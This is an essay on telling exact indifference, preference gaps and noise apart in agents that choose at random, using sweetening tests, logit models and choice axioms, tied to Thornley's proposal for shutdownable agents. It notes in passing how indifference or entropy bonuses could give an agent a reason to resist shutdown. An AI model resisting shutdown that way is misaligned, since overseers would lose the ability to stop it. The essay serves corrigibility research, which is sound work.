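# Telling indifference, incomplete preferences and noise apart in agents that choose at random

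## Sweetening tests, indifference and incomplete preferences

A sweetening test is a way to find out why an agent (a person or a computer program) has no settled choice between two options. The tester makes one option slightly better, offers the pair again, and checks whether the choice changes. Philosophers and economists use this reasoning to tell exact indifference, where the agent finds two options equally good, from incomplete preferences, where the agent neither ranks one option above the other nor ranks them equal. The same question now comes up for artificial agents, some of which researchers deliberately train to choose at random. But an agent that picks one option today and the other tomorrow may simply be making mistakes, which make the test much harder to interpret.

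Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, uses an ice cream example that shows the test without that complication. A customer choosing between pistachio and mint takes pistachio on some days and mint on others. Then the shop gets chocolate chips, and she always takes mint with chips over plain mint. The test is what she chooses when offered pistachio and mint with chips.

X is pistachio, Y is mint and Y+ is mint with chips. Assuming the customer never errs, and so never takes an option she likes less, her choices can vary only when she prefers neither option. If X and Y were exactly tied, the chips would break the tie and she would take Y+ over X every time. If she still sometimes takes X over Y+, X and Y were not tied. She has a preference gap between them, meaning that she prefers neither but does not find them equally good.

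### Definitions and a short proof

A ≻ B means that the agent strictly prefers A to B, and A ∼ B means that it is indifferent, so that A and B are exactly equally good for it. Weak preference, A ≽ B, means that A is at least as good as B, so it holds when either A ≻ B or A ∼ B. Preferences are complete when, for every pair of options, A ≽ B or B ≽ A. They are transitive when A ≽ B and B ≽ C imply A ≽ C. A preference gap is a pair for which neither A ≽ B nor B ≽ A holds, and an agent with at least one such pair has incomplete preferences.

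Economists usually represent preferences with a utility function u, which assigns one real number to each option, a higher number to a preferred option and the same number to options that tie. No such function fits the customer who goes on choosing both pistachio and mint with chips:

1. If X and Y tie, then u(X) = u(Y).
2. If X and Y+ tie, then u(X) = u(Y+).
3. So u(Y) = u(Y+), which contradicts u(Y+) > u(Y), her preference for the chips.

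The conclusion follows from transitivity, without the numbers. Suppose X ∼ Y and Y+ ≻ Y. Then Y+ ≽ Y and Y ≽ X, so Y+ ≽ X. If X ≽ Y+ also held, then Y ≽ X and X ≽ Y+ would give Y ≽ Y+, which is false. So Y+ ≻ X, and a customer who never errs and is indifferent between pistachio and mint must always choose mint with chips over pistachio.

Someone could still keep completeness by giving up transitivity. Suppose a customer ranks all flavors on a single scale but notices a difference only when it exceeds 1.5 points. Mint scores 0, pistachio 1 and mint with chips 2. She notices the chips (a difference of 2) but notices no difference between pistachio and either kind of mint. Her choices among the three match those of the customer with a gap.

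Sweetening the other option as well closes most of the loophole. Let X+ be pistachio with honey, which she always prefers to plain pistachio, and suppose that she has no preference between Y+ and X and none between X+ and Y. If she had a threshold t on a single scale, these four facts would give

u(Y+) > u(Y) + t ≥ u(X+) > u(X) + t ≥ u(Y+),

so that u(Y+) would be greater than itself. The two-sided test therefore rules out the customer with a dull palate, provided that the dullness is the same for every pair. If pistachio and mint are harder to compare with each other than two kinds of mint are, the derivation fails.

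### The small-improvement argument

Philosophers call this reasoning the small-improvement argument. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, Joseph Raz gave a well-known case in 1986 in which a person could have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better, and a slight improvement to the legal career does not make it better than the musical one. Chang (2002) named the argument in *The possibility of parity*. Versions about preference are older; Leonard Savage hinted at one in 1954, and Duncan Luce published one in 1958 that he credited to Howard Raiffa. Hare (2010), in *Take the sugar*, gives the statement closest to the two-sided test. He describes a lack of preference that is "insensitive to mild sweetening": he prefers A+ to A and B+ to B, but has no preference between A and B+ or between A+ and B. Economists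 came to incomplete preferences separately, through utility theory. Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, built a counterpart to standard expected utility theory that does not assume that every pair of alternatives is comparable. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2001), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, showed that a set of utility functions can represent such preferences where a single function cannot.

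Philosophers disagree about what the argument proves. Raz concluded that the two careers are incomparable, and Boot defends that reading. Chang holds that they stand in a fourth relation, called "on a par", beyond better, worse and equal. John Broome and others think that one of the three ordinary relations may hold but that it is indeterminate which. Much of this dispute makes no difference to someone who only observes choices, because a person who regards two careers as on a par and a person who regards them as incomparable may both go on picking either after a small raise. A more important reply is that one career may be better and the chooser does not know which. Her choices can then look like those of someone with a gap in their preferences even though a full ranking exists, because her wavering comes from ignorance that a small raise does little to resolve.

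### Local and global gaps

The customer's gap has limits. Thornley remarks that he would take the pistachio if the shop studded the mint with raisins, so his own lack of preference is a local gap, one that survives a small change but not a large one. Thornley's *The Shutdown Problem* gives another example, a choice between working as an accountant and working as a clown, at salaries where one more dollar for either job would not create a preference. A million more presumably would. A global gap survives a sweetener of any size. Thornley wants to build artificial agents with global gaps. Under his proposal, POST, an agent has no preference between being shut down early and being shut down late, however good or bad the rest of either outcome is.

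Both local and global gaps can arise if an agent scores every option with two utility functions and prefers one option to another only if it is at least as good on both scales and better on one. If X scores (3, 1) and Y scores (1, 3), there is a gap between them. Adding a sweetener of size ε to both of Y's scores gives Y+ = (1 + ε, 3 + ε). While ε is below 2, Y+ is still worse than X on the first scale, so the gap remains. At ε = 2, the first scores are equal and Y+ is ahead on the second, so the agent takes Y+ every time. But if the sweetener is money, and money counts only on the second scale, Y's first score stays at 1 and no amount of money closes the gap. The same two options can therefore have a local gap for one kind of improvement and a global gap for another, so a tester who reports a global gap should say what the sweetener was.

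The size of the sweetener matters as much as its kind. If a tester tried only ε = 5, added to both scales, this agent would switch completely to Y+, as an indifferent agent would. To establish indifference, the tester would have to try every improvement, however small. Thornley illustrates this strict standard with two envelopes that each hold three dollar bills. Adding a bill to either envelope would settle the choice, and so would any other improvement. No finite series of trials can confirm that the tie breaks under *every* sweetener, or that a gap survives every sweetener. Refuting indifference is easier, because a single sweetener that fails to settle the choice is enough if the agent never errs.

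### Defining preference by behavior

So far the customer has had likes and dislikes that explain her choices. It is less clear what a computer program's likes and dislikes would be. Thornley lists several things that a preference for X over Y might involve, including a disposition to choose X, a feeling of being happier at the prospect of X, and a judgment that X is better. He defines preference only by the disposition to choose, because the aim is to control whether an agent resists shutdown, which is a matter of behavior.

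Let P(A,B) be the probability that the agent chooses A when offered A and B. On the behavioral definition, the agent prefers A to B if and only if it would always choose A, so that P(A,B) = 1. It lacks a preference if it would choose at random, so that P(A,B) lies strictly between 0 and 1. A sweetening of Y is any option the agent prefers to Y, and a souring of Y is any option to which it prefers Y. If the agent lacks a preference between A and B, it is indifferent when every sweetening and souring of either option would create a preference, and it has a gap when some sweetening or souring would not. Thornley departs from the usual practice of starting with weak preference, which he finds complicated to define in terms of dispositions to choose. He notes that the two sets of definitions agree if weak preference is transitive and the range of available options is rich enough. One could instead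 say that an agent lacks a preference when it would keep whichever option it already holds and decline to trade, which it might do without ever choosing at random.

Taken literally, the definition counts any noise at all as a lack of preference. Suppose a customer loves chocolate chips, but her finger slips on the order screen once in a thousand orders. P(Y+,Y) is 0.999, so by the definition she lacks a preference between mint with chips and plain mint. If her finger can slip on any order, she has no preferences at all. A sweetening is by definition a preferred option, so for her there are no sweetenings. Each of her lacks of preference is then trivially sensitive to all sweetenings, and the definitions make her indifferent between all the flavors in the shop. Donald Davidson and Jacob Marschak saw a version of this problem in 1959. *Learning to Maximize (Expected) Utility* (Dohmen and Gerasimou,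 2024) quotes their warning that treating each inconsistent choice as a case of indifference "would probably make indifference all-pervasive".

The obvious fix is to require reliable choice rather than perfect choice, and *The Shutdown Problem* does use the word "reliably". But with a cut-off for reliability, a noisy agent with complete preferences can still meet the definition of a preference gap. Suppose an agent ranks everything on one utility scale. It chooses an option that is one unit better 90 percent of the time, and an option that is two units better about 99 percent of the time. (Logit noise, a standard model of random choice, produces figures like these.) Let "reliably" mean at least 95 percent of the time, and let Y have utility 0, X 1 and Y+ 2. The agent reliably chooses Y+ over Y, but it does not reliably choose between X and Y or between X and Y+, so it has a preference gap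 by the revised definition. The two-sided test would catch this agent, because a cut-off on a single scale works like the threshold of the customer with the dull palate. It might miss an agent whose noise level varied from pair to pair.

Measuring randomness by degrees does not remove the ambiguity either. *Towards shutdownable agents*, an experimental paper on training agents to satisfy POST, adopts the behavioral definition and measures lack of preference by the Shannon entropy of the agent's choice of shutdown time. With two available times, the measure is 0 if the agent always chooses the same one and 1 if it chooses each half the time. An agent that wants the later time but chooses the earlier one by mistake one time in ten would score 0.47, though it does not lack a preference in the ordinary sense. The paper considers whether its training method is "just adding noise" and reports several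 checks for this. An October 2026 update adds that the order in which the options were listed had partly driven some of the earlier results on language models, and that the experiments had been rerun.

### Three explanations and what depends on them

An agent that sometimes chooses X and sometimes Y may be noisy, meaning that it ranks one above the other but sometimes fails to choose it. It may be indifferent, in which case it loses nothing by picking either. Or it may have a preference gap and pick at random because its preferences don't determine how the two compare. Dohmen and Gerasimou list limited attention, costly information and deliberate randomization among other common explanations of inconsistent choice in humans, and add that indifference has had little systematic study. In their experiment, 308 people faced 15 choice problems involving money lotteries five times each. About a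 quarter of the participants behaved like consistent utility maximizers in all 75 decisions, and around half of those revealed at least one indifference between distinct lotteries. This suggests that exact ties are common enough to take seriously, at least with simple lotteries and on this way of reading repeated choices.

The explanations also differ in their consequences. A customer with a gap who holds mint with chips might swap it for pistachio, then later swap the pistachio for plain mint, ending up with less than she started with. A customer who was indifferent between pistachio and plain mint, and who made no mistakes, would refuse the first swap. For shutdown, however, indifference is riskier than a gap. An agent that is exactly indifferent between early and late shutdown gains a reason to resist as soon as staying on becomes slightly more rewarding. An agent with a global gap gains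 no such reason, while a noisy agent may have wanted to stay on from the start.

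## How logit noise responds to a small improvement

The ice cream customer never took a flavor she liked less. Most choosers sometimes do, and economists and machine learning researchers often model this with logit noise: the agent chooses each option with a probability proportional to the exponential of its utility divided by a temperature τ. For a choice between Y and X,

P(Y,X) = exp(u(Y)/τ) / [exp(u(Y)/τ) + exp(u(X)/τ)].

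The formula is simpler in log-odds. The odds of Y are the probability of choosing Y divided by the probability of choosing X, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio:

log-odds of Y over X = (u(Y) − u(X)) / τ.

When the utilities are equal, the log-odds are zero and the agent chooses each option with probability one half. As the difference grows, the agent chooses the better option more often, but never with certainty. Two very different explanations of why an agent's choices vary lead to this rule.

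### An agent rewarded for randomness

In reinforcement learning, a program learns from rewards which actions to take. Left alone it may settle on one action too early, so researchers often add a bonus for keeping its choices unpredictable. The usual bonus is τ times the Shannon entropy of the choice probabilities. If p is the probability of choosing Y, the program maximizes

p·u(Y) + (1 − p)·u(X) + τ·H(p), where H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p).

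Raising p slightly changes expected utility at the rate u(Y) − u(X) and changes the entropy bonus at the rate −τ log(p/(1 − p)). At the best p the two cancel, so

log(p/(1 − p)) = (u(Y) − u(X)) / τ,

which is the logit rule. The objective is strictly concave, so no other p does as well. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, proves the same result for any number of options.

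Suppose that τ is 1, that mint with chips is worth 1 and that plain mint is worth 0. An agent that always takes the chips scores 1, while one that flips a coin scores 0.5 plus an entropy bonus of 0.693, or 1.193. The highest possible score is 1.313, which the agent gets by taking the chips 73.1 percent of the time. So by its own objective, it makes no mistake when it takes plain mint about a quarter of the time. It also never drops an option entirely, because the entropy bonus rises infinitely steeply as a probability leaves zero. *Fenchel-Young Estimators of Perturbed Utility Models* (2026) points out that a quadratic penalty, by contrast, does allow probabilities of exactly zero.

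In a task with many steps, u is long-run value, including the entropy bonuses the agent expects to receive later. These bonuses can make the agent favor staying switched on.

### An agent whose tastes fluctuate

The random utility model omits the reward for randomness. Each time the agent chooses, a new random shock shifts each option's utility, and the agent takes the option with the higher resulting utility. It compares u(Y) + τg with u(X) + τh, where g and h are independent draws from the Gumbel distribution, for which the probability of a draw below x is exp(−e^(−x)).

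Write d for (u(Y) − u(X))/τ. The agent picks Y when h is less than g + d. If g happens to equal x, this has probability exp(−e^(−(x+d))). Averaging over all values of g, with the substitution t = e^(−x), gives

P(Y,X) = ∫₀^∞ exp(−t(1 + e^(−d))) dt = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)),

and this is the logit rule again. *Physics and Financial Economics (1776-2014)* (2014) credits the result to Holman and Marley. Economists know the rule best through Daniel McFadden's work of the 1970s, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) identifies his multinomial logit model with the "softmax" policy of reinforcement learning.

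Language models also choose this way. A model gives each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) a raw score, then samples a token at random. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, show that standard sampling is exactly a random utility model, with the scores as utilities and the sampling temperature as τ. A model trained with an entropy bonus therefore has two temperatures, the weight τ on the bonus and the sampling temperature T. Training to the optimum produces scores equal to u/τ plus a constant, and sampling divides the score differences by T, so the log-odds of Y over X are (u(Y) − u(X))/(τT).

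Kang proves that observed behavior cannot statistically distinguish the entropy account from the shock account. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that this is because the entropy term equals the average shock attached to the option the agent chooses. When two options tie at τ = 1, an agent that picks the option with the larger of two mean-zero shocks gains 0.693 on average, which is the entropy of a fair coin flip. According to *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention* (2017), the correspondence extends beyond logit because each distribution of shocks has its own generalized entropy. A sweetening test that records only choices therefore cannot show whether a logit agent varies its choices because it gains from doing so or because its tastes fluctuate.

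### A penalty for departing from a reference policy

Developers who train a language model on human ratings usually start from a model that already writes well, and they penalize the new model for drifting away from it. The starting model is the reference policy. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that most practical training methods of this kind include such a penalty. Its usual form is a weight, which can again be written τ, times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. If the reference policy chooses Y with probability q, the agent maximizes

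p·u(Y) + (1 − p)·u(X) − τ·[p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))].

The same calculus as before gives

log-odds of Y over X = log(q/(1 − q)) + (u(Y) − u(X)) / τ.

The reference probabilities set a fixed bias, which the utilities push up or down. The bias is zero when the reference probability q is one half. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (Dymetman, 2026) shows that the objective reduces to expected utility plus entropy when the reference is uniform.

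If the reference policy chooses Y 20 percent of the time, the bias is −1.386. An agent that values X and Y equally will still choose Y 20 percent of the time, at any temperature τ. It will choose them equally often only if Y's utility exceeds X's by 1.386τ. An even split therefore indicates equal utility only if the reference policy was also evenly split.

A tester also can't read τ directly from the training settings. Some developers replace the reference policy with the current model several times during training, and *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) derives that k rounds of this act like dividing the penalty weight by k. In its experiments, replacing the reference still earned a higher true reward than lowering the weight, so the two are not fully interchangeable. The formula also describes the best possible policy,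 which training may not reach. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that when the penalty is small and the network cannot represent the ideal policy, training tends to collapse onto a few outputs.

### How far a sweetener moves the choice

Let Y+ have utility u(Y) + ε. With no reference bias, or with a bias that treats Y and Y+ alike, replacing Y by Y+ raises the log-odds against X by ε/τ. The change in probability depends on where it starts:

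| Probability of Y over X before sweetening | After, ε/τ = 0.1 | After, ε/τ = 1 | After, ε/τ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.109 | 0.232 | 0.943 |
| 0.5 | 0.525 | 0.731 | 0.993 |
| 0.9 | 0.909 | 0.961 | 0.999 |

For small sweeteners there is a simple formula for the rate of change. If z is the log-odds, P = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and differentiating gives P(1 − P). Since z rises by 1/τ for each unit of ε,

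dP/dε = P(1 − P) / τ.

The rate is greatest when P is one half, where it equals 1/(4τ). Multiplying this rate by ε gives an estimated rise of 0.025 when ε/τ is 0.1, which is correct to three decimals. When ε/τ is 1, the estimate is 0.25 but the true rise is 0.231, because the curve flattens as P moves away from one half. The test is therefore most sensitive at an even split, and an agent that already chooses Y 90 percent of the time responds much less to the same improvement.

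These results depend on ε and τ only through the ratio ε/τ. If utility is linear in dollars, a one-dollar sweetener at τ = 1 has the same effect as a ten-dollar sweetener at τ = 10. Bierlaire's *Note on the scale parameter* makes the general point that choice data identify only the product of utility and the scale parameter (the inverse of the temperature), so econometricians commonly fix the scale at 1. A small change in P(Y+,X) is therefore ambiguous to a tester, because the noise may be large or the agent may hardly care about the chocolate chips.

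### An equality that holds at every temperature

The way around this is to offer Y+ against plain Y as well. Suppose there is no reference bias and P(Y,X) is one half. Then u(Y) = u(X), so Y+ is better than X by exactly as much as it is better than Y, and

P(Y+,X) = P(Y+,Y).

The tester doesn't need to know ε or τ, because each is the same in both comparisons. If a customer splits evenly between pistachio and mint, and takes mint with chips over plain mint 73 percent of the time, then under logit noise she must also take it over pistachio 73 percent of the time. Suppose she instead takes mint with chips over plain mint 95 percent of the time and over pistachio only 55 percent of the time. The log-odds are 2.94 and 0.20, and fitting both would require a temperature about fifteen times as high for one pair as for the other. A preference gap between pistachio and mint would produce this pattern,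 since adding chips decides the choice between two kinds of mint but has little effect on the choice between mint and pistachio.

Logit's particular curve plays no part in the equality. It follows from simple scalability, the assumption that a choice probability depends only on where the two options stand on one utility scale. Si (2026), in *Is Complexity the Problem?*, writes this as P(A,B) = F(u(A), u(B)), where F rises strictly with its first argument, falls strictly with its second, and satisfies F(a,b) = 1 − F(b,a). The derivation is short:

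1. Setting a = b gives F(a,a) = 1 − F(a,a), so F(a,a) is one half.
2. F is strictly increasing in its first argument, so F(u(Y), u(X)) can equal one half only if u(Y) = u(X).
3. Therefore F(u(Y+), u(X)) = F(u(Y+), u(Y)).

Many models of noise meet the assumption. They include probit, which replaces Gumbel shocks with normally distributed ones, and every other model that adds independent shocks from one common distribution to every option. They also include the perturbed utility models that Fudenberg, Iijima and Strzalecki (2015) characterized in *Stochastic Choice and Revealed Perturbed Utility*, in which an agent maximizes expected utility plus some nonlinear function of its choice probabilities, such as entropy. So when the equality fails, switching from logit to probit won't explain the failure. Noise that differs from pair to pair, as in the models in He and Natenzon's *Moderate Utility*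 (2023), can still make the equality fail without any preference gap.

A tester will seldom find a pair that splits exactly evenly, but the check can be adapted for uneven pairs. Ryan (2019), in *Stochastic EU*, cites a 1969 theorem of Tversky and Russo that simple scalability is equivalent to a strict form of strong stochastic transitivity. This condition requires that if an agent chooses A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, it chooses A over C at least as often as it makes either of those choices. With Y+, Y and X as A, B and C, P(Y+,X) must be at least as large as P(Y+,Y) if P(Y,X) is at least one half. So the tester should sweeten whichever option the agent already chooses more often. If Y+ then beats X less often than it beats Y, no model with a single utility scale of this kind fits, whatever the shape of the noise. Sweetening the less popular option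 can't rule out these models in this way, because they also predict that Y+ will beat X less often than it beats Y.

Logit makes a sharper prediction for uneven pairs. Since log-odds are differences in utility divided by a common τ, they add:

log-odds(Y+,X) = log-odds(Y+,Y) + log-odds(Y,X).

For example, an agent that chooses Y over X 40 percent of the time and Y+ over Y 90 percent of the time has odds of 2/3 and 9. Under logit noise, the odds of Y+ over X should be their product, 6, which is a probability of 0.857. Unlike the equality, this prediction depends on the form of the noise. Under probit, the same two figures give 0.848, because z-scores add. The difference is small, but a tester who finds a small failure of additivity has to allow for it.

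### Correcting for the reference policy

A bias from a reference policy can upset the check, but does not always. Suppose the reference model favors pistachio, choosing it 80 percent of the time against either kind of mint, and is even between the two kinds of mint. The bias then acts like extra utility for pistachio. If training has brought P(Y,X) to one half, mint's higher reward must offset the bias, and adding chips to mint raises its log-odds by ε/τ against both pistachio and plain mint. The equality therefore holds even though X and Y have different rewards.

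The result is different when the bias depends on how the tester presents the options. Suppose the reference model chooses the first-listed option 80 percent of the time, X and Y have equal rewards, and ε/τ is 1. If Y+ is listed second against X, its log-odds are −1.386 + 1, so the agent chooses it 40 percent of the time. If Y+ is listed first against Y, its log-odds are 1.386 + 1, so the agent chooses it 92 percent of the time. This looks like a large preference gap, but it comes entirely from the order of the list. Averaging the log-odds over both orders recovers the correct value of 1, or a probability of 73.1 percent. Pooling the choices from both orders gives 66 percent for each pair, which satisfies the equality but makes the sweetener look weaker than it is.

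Where a tester can measure the reference model directly, a more general correction is available. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) writes the optimal policy in logarithmic form, as the log of the reference probability plus the reward divided by the penalty weight, plus a constant. So for each pair one can subtract the reference model's log-odds from the agent's. If D(A,B) is what remains, it equals (u(A) − u(B))/τ, and the check becomes

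D(Y+,X) = D(Y+,Y) + D(Y,X).

The corrected check tests the rewards that training added, so the uncorrected check is the relevant one for predicting how the finished agent will behave. For example, a reference model might choose Y+ over Y 99 percent of the time but split evenly between X and either version of Y. After training with equal rewards for X and Y and an ε/τ of only 0.1, the agent would choose Y+ over Y 99.1 percent of the time and Y+ over X 52.5 percent of the time. It would fail the uncorrected check and pass the corrected one. On a behavioral definition of preference, this agent may well have a gap, inherited from the reference model.

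Such an inherited gap can only be local, because a finite bias adds a fixed amount to the log-odds, which a large enough sweetener outweighs. At ε/τ = 5, the same agent takes Y+ over X 99.3 percent of the time. But if the reference model never chooses an option, no finite reward can make the policy choose it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that as the penalty weight goes to zero, the policy concentrates on the highest-reward responses among those the reference supports.

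### Very low and very high temperatures

With a tied pair, a sweetener of 0.01 and no reference bias, the agent chooses Y+ over X 50.25 percent of the time at τ = 1, 73.1 percent at τ = 0.01, and more than 99.99 percent at τ = 0.001. As τ goes to zero, ε/τ grows without limit for any positive sweetener ε, while the log-odds of the unsweetened tie stay at zero. In the limit, the sweetener raises the choice probability from one half to one, as it would for an exactly indifferent agent that never errs.

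Exact indifference is therefore the limiting case of logit noise at a tie. With a reference policy that chooses Y 20 percent of the time, the jump is from 0.2 to one instead, so an indifferent agent need not split its choices evenly. At any positive temperature, the probability rises gradually. An agent that splits evenly at a tie needs a sweetener of about 4.6τ to choose Y+ 99 percent of the time, and a sweetener smaller than a tenth of τ moves the probability by less than 0.025. A tester who sees a sharp response can conclude that τ is small compared with the sweetener, but not that τ is zero.

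A high temperature has the opposite effect. Suppose that a customer values mint with chips one unit above both pistachio and plain mint, and that τ is 20. She chooses mint with chips over pistachio 51.2 percent of the time. She has a complete ranking and prefers mint with chips, but the noise nearly hides that preference. A tester who expected the chips to break a tie would see almost no response, and might wrongly report a preference gap. The comparison with plain mint guards against this error, because the customer chooses mint with chips only 51.2 percent of the time there too. The improvement was too small relative to the noise, so the tester needs a larger one or far more trials.

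Lowering a language model's sampling temperature exaggerates every imbalance in its choices, so it can't show whether an imbalance comes from noise on a single scale or from a preference gap. In either case, a model that chooses Y+ over X 55 percent of the time at the ordinary setting would choose it more than 99.99 percent of the time at one-fiftieth of that temperature. Changing the temperature multiplies the log-odds for all three pairs by the same factor, so if the log-odds didn't add up before, they still won't.

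## Testing for indifference and incompleteness by which options are ever chosen

The checks on logit noise compare how often an agent chooses each option. Another approach, from economics, uses only whether the agent ever chooses each option. A customer who takes plain mint once in fifty visits then counts the same as one who takes it every other visit. This throws away a lot of information, but it needs no assumption about the shape of the noise.

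Eliaz and Ok (2006), in *Indifference or indecisiveness?*, argued that an observer may be able to tell indifference from indecisiveness, their word for a preference gap. They were responding to a common belief in economics that the preferences a person reveals by choosing must be complete. Their theory gives each menu a choice set, which contains all the options the agent finds acceptable. Ok and Tserenjigmid (2022), in *Indifference, indecisiveness, experimentation, and stochastic choice*, extended the approach to random choice by counting an option as acceptable if the agent chooses it with positive probability.

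Write P(A; S) for the probability that the agent chooses A from a menu S. For a menu of two options this is just P(A,B). Ok and Tserenjigmid define two kinds of random choice:

- Choice is "induced by indifference" if some complete and transitive preference fits it in the following way: in every menu, P(A; S) > 0 exactly when A is at least as good as everything else in S.
- Choice is "induced by lack of strict preference" if some transitive preference, which may be incomplete, fits it in a weaker way: in every menu, P(A; S) > 0 exactly when nothing in S is strictly better than A.

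Every agent of the first kind is also of the second kind, because when preferences are complete, an option that nothing beats is at least as good as every other option. Under both definitions, the agent strictly prefers A to B if and only if P(A,B) = 1.

### How a third option separates a tie from a gap

If the agent sometimes chooses A over B and sometimes B over A, the first definition makes the pair a tie. The second leaves it open whether the pair is a tie or a gap, and the difference has no effect on which options the agent ever chooses. Ok and Tserenjigmid settle it with a rule from the 2006 paper. A and B are tied only if the agent treats them alike in every comparison with a third option. That is, for every C,

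A ≻ C if and only if B ≻ C, and C ≻ A if and only if C ≻ B.

Any other pair without a strict preference is a gap. A preorder is a preference relation that is transitive and ranks each option as equal to itself, and a preorder that follows this rule is called regular. The second definition requires a regular preorder. Ok and Tserenjigmid prove that at most one regular preorder fits any given pattern of choice, so the choices determine which pairs are ties and which are gaps.

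Ribeiro (2016), in *Preordens regulares e indiferença comportamental*, explains regularity as a demand for proof that two options are incomparable. The proof must be a third option that the agent ranks strictly against one of them but not against the other, such as a sweetened version of one. If a customer always takes mint with chips over plain mint but wavers between mint with chips and pistachio, then pistachio and plain mint are not tied.

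Where no such third option exists, the rule treats the two options as tied by default. Ribeiro gives an example in which an agent wavers between x and y but never chooses z when x or y is available. This behavior fits a preference that ranks x and y as equal, and also one that leaves them unranked. Both preferences put x and y above z and produce the same choice set in every menu, but only the one with the tie is regular. More generally, Ribeiro proves that among all preorders with the same strict preferences, exactly one is regular, and it has the most ties and the fewest unranked pairs.

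A verdict of indifference therefore depends on which options the tester has tried. If a shop sells only pistachio, mint and a stale vanilla that the customer always refuses, the customer counts as indifferent between pistachio and mint under the rule. If the shop adds mint with chips, the verdict may change to incompleteness. Adding more flavors can't reverse that change, because the option that revealed the incompleteness will still reveal it.

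### The axioms

A tester can't observe a preference relation directly, so Ok and Tserenjigmid restate each definition as conditions on choice probabilities, and three axioms are enough to do this.

The Stochastic Chernoff Axiom concerns menus that shrink. If the agent sometimes chooses A from a large menu, it sometimes chooses A from any smaller menu that still contains it:

if A ∈ S ⊆ T and P(A; T) > 0, then P(A; S) > 0.

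The Stochastic β-Axiom concerns options that hold their own in a pair. Suppose the agent sometimes chooses B from a menu S, and sometimes chooses A when offered only A and B. Then it must sometimes choose A from S:

if P(A,B) > 0 for **some** B in S with P(B; S) > 0, then P(A; S) > 0.

The Stochastic Condorcet Axiom changes one word:

if P(A,B) > 0 for **every** B in S with P(B; S) > 0, then P(A; S) > 0.

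Random choice is induced by indifference if and only if it satisfies the Chernoff and β axioms. It is induced by lack of strict preference if and only if it satisfies the Chernoff and Condorcet axioms.

The change from "some" to "every" reflects the difference between complete and incomplete preferences. Under complete preferences, an agent that sometimes takes A over B finds A at least as good as B. If B is among the best options in the menu, then by transitivity A is too, so one comparison is enough. If preferences may be incomplete, knowing that B doesn't beat A doesn't tell us whether another option C does, so A has to be compared with C as well.

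It is enough, though, to compare A with the options the agent sometimes chooses. Suppose some option C, which the agent never chooses from the menu, is better than A. Since the menu is finite, something the agent does choose must be better than C, and by transitivity also better than A. Lombardi (2007), in *What Kind of Preference Maximization Does the Weak Axiom of Revealed Non-inferiority Characterize?*, connects the corresponding axiom for choice sets with a similar idea, that no available option dominates a chosen one and each discarded option is dominated by some chosen one.

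Incomplete preferences can't explain every pattern of choice. Suppose a customer always takes mint with two toppings over mint with one, and mint with one over plain mint, but sometimes takes plain mint over mint with two toppings. Her strict choices are not transitive, so neither a complete nor an incomplete preference fits them.

These checks are straightforward when the tester can offer whichever menus the axioms involve, but a researcher with, say, old sales records can't choose the menus. Ribeiro (2025), in *Are People Maximizing an Incomplete Preference?*, reports a result with Daniel Cajueiro that dropping completeness in such cases makes it computationally hard to test whether choices fit a preference.

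### The three-option example

Ok and Tserenjigmid illustrate the difference with options x, y and z. The agent chooses x half the time against y and half the time against z, but always chooses y over z. From all three, it chooses x and y half the time each. Put pistachio for x, mint with chips for y and plain mint for z, and this is the sweetening test:

- P(X,Y) = 1/2
- P(X,Y+) = 1/2
- P(Y+,Y) = 1

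Indifference fails here, as it did for the customer who never errs, because if both kinds of mint tied with pistachio, they would also tie with each other. The β-Axiom fails on the menu of all three. The agent sometimes takes plain mint over pistachio and sometimes takes pistachio from the full menu, so the axiom requires it to sometimes take plain mint from the full menu too, but it never does.

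The Condorcet Axiom does not require this, because plain mint is never chosen over mint with chips. The example satisfies this axiom and the Chernoff Axiom, so it is induced by lack of strict preference. The regular preorder behind it ranks mint with chips above plain mint and leaves pistachio incomparable to both.

This argument does not depend on even splits, whereas the comparison of frequencies under logit noise needed an even split or a correction for an uneven one. Indifference would fail in the same way if the customer took pistachio over plain mint 90 percent of the time and over mint with chips 20 percent of the time. The menu of three also lets the tester refute the gap explanation. If a customer never takes plain mint when the only alternative is mint with chips, but sometimes takes it when pistachio is also on the menu, she violates the Chernoff Axiom, and no preference of either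 kind explains her choices.

### Agents that give every option some chance

These tests depend on probabilities of exactly zero. The conclusion of each axiom is that some probability is positive, so an agent that gives every option a positive probability in every menu satisfies all three automatically. Its choices therefore count as induced by indifference, with every option tied.

A softmax policy, which follows the logit rule, gives every option some chance of being chosen. If mint with chips is worth 10 units more than plain mint, an agent with this policy at a temperature of 1 takes plain mint about once in 22,000 choices. The test still treats the two as tied. Ok and Tserenjigmid give a milder example of an agent that chooses x over y 99 percent of the time. They find it more plausible that this agent prefers x and occasionally errs, and they remark that "possibly induced by indifference"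 might be a better name for the condition.

A preference gap can also be hidden in this way. If the agent in the three-option example mistakenly chose plain mint over mint with chips once in a million choices, the test would classify it as indifferent. The test can't distinguish indifference from a preference gap in an agent that has some chance of choosing any option.

Real data bring the opposite problem, because a tester sees a limited number of choices. Horan points out in *Extended Luce Rules* that a small sample is unlikely to include draws from the tails of an agent's fluctuating utilities, so an option that the agent would occasionally choose may never appear among the recorded choices. Suppose a logit agent at temperature 1 values plain mint at 0, pistachio at 3 and mint with chips at 6. It chooses the worse option about 4.7 percent of the time when the values differ by 3, and about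 0.25 percent of the time when they differ by 6. If a tester offers each pair 100 times, there is about a 77 percent chance that mint with chips always beats plain mint while the choices in both pairs with pistachio are mixed. This pattern looks like a preference gap even though the agent has a complete ranking.

### Experimentation and the order of the probabilities

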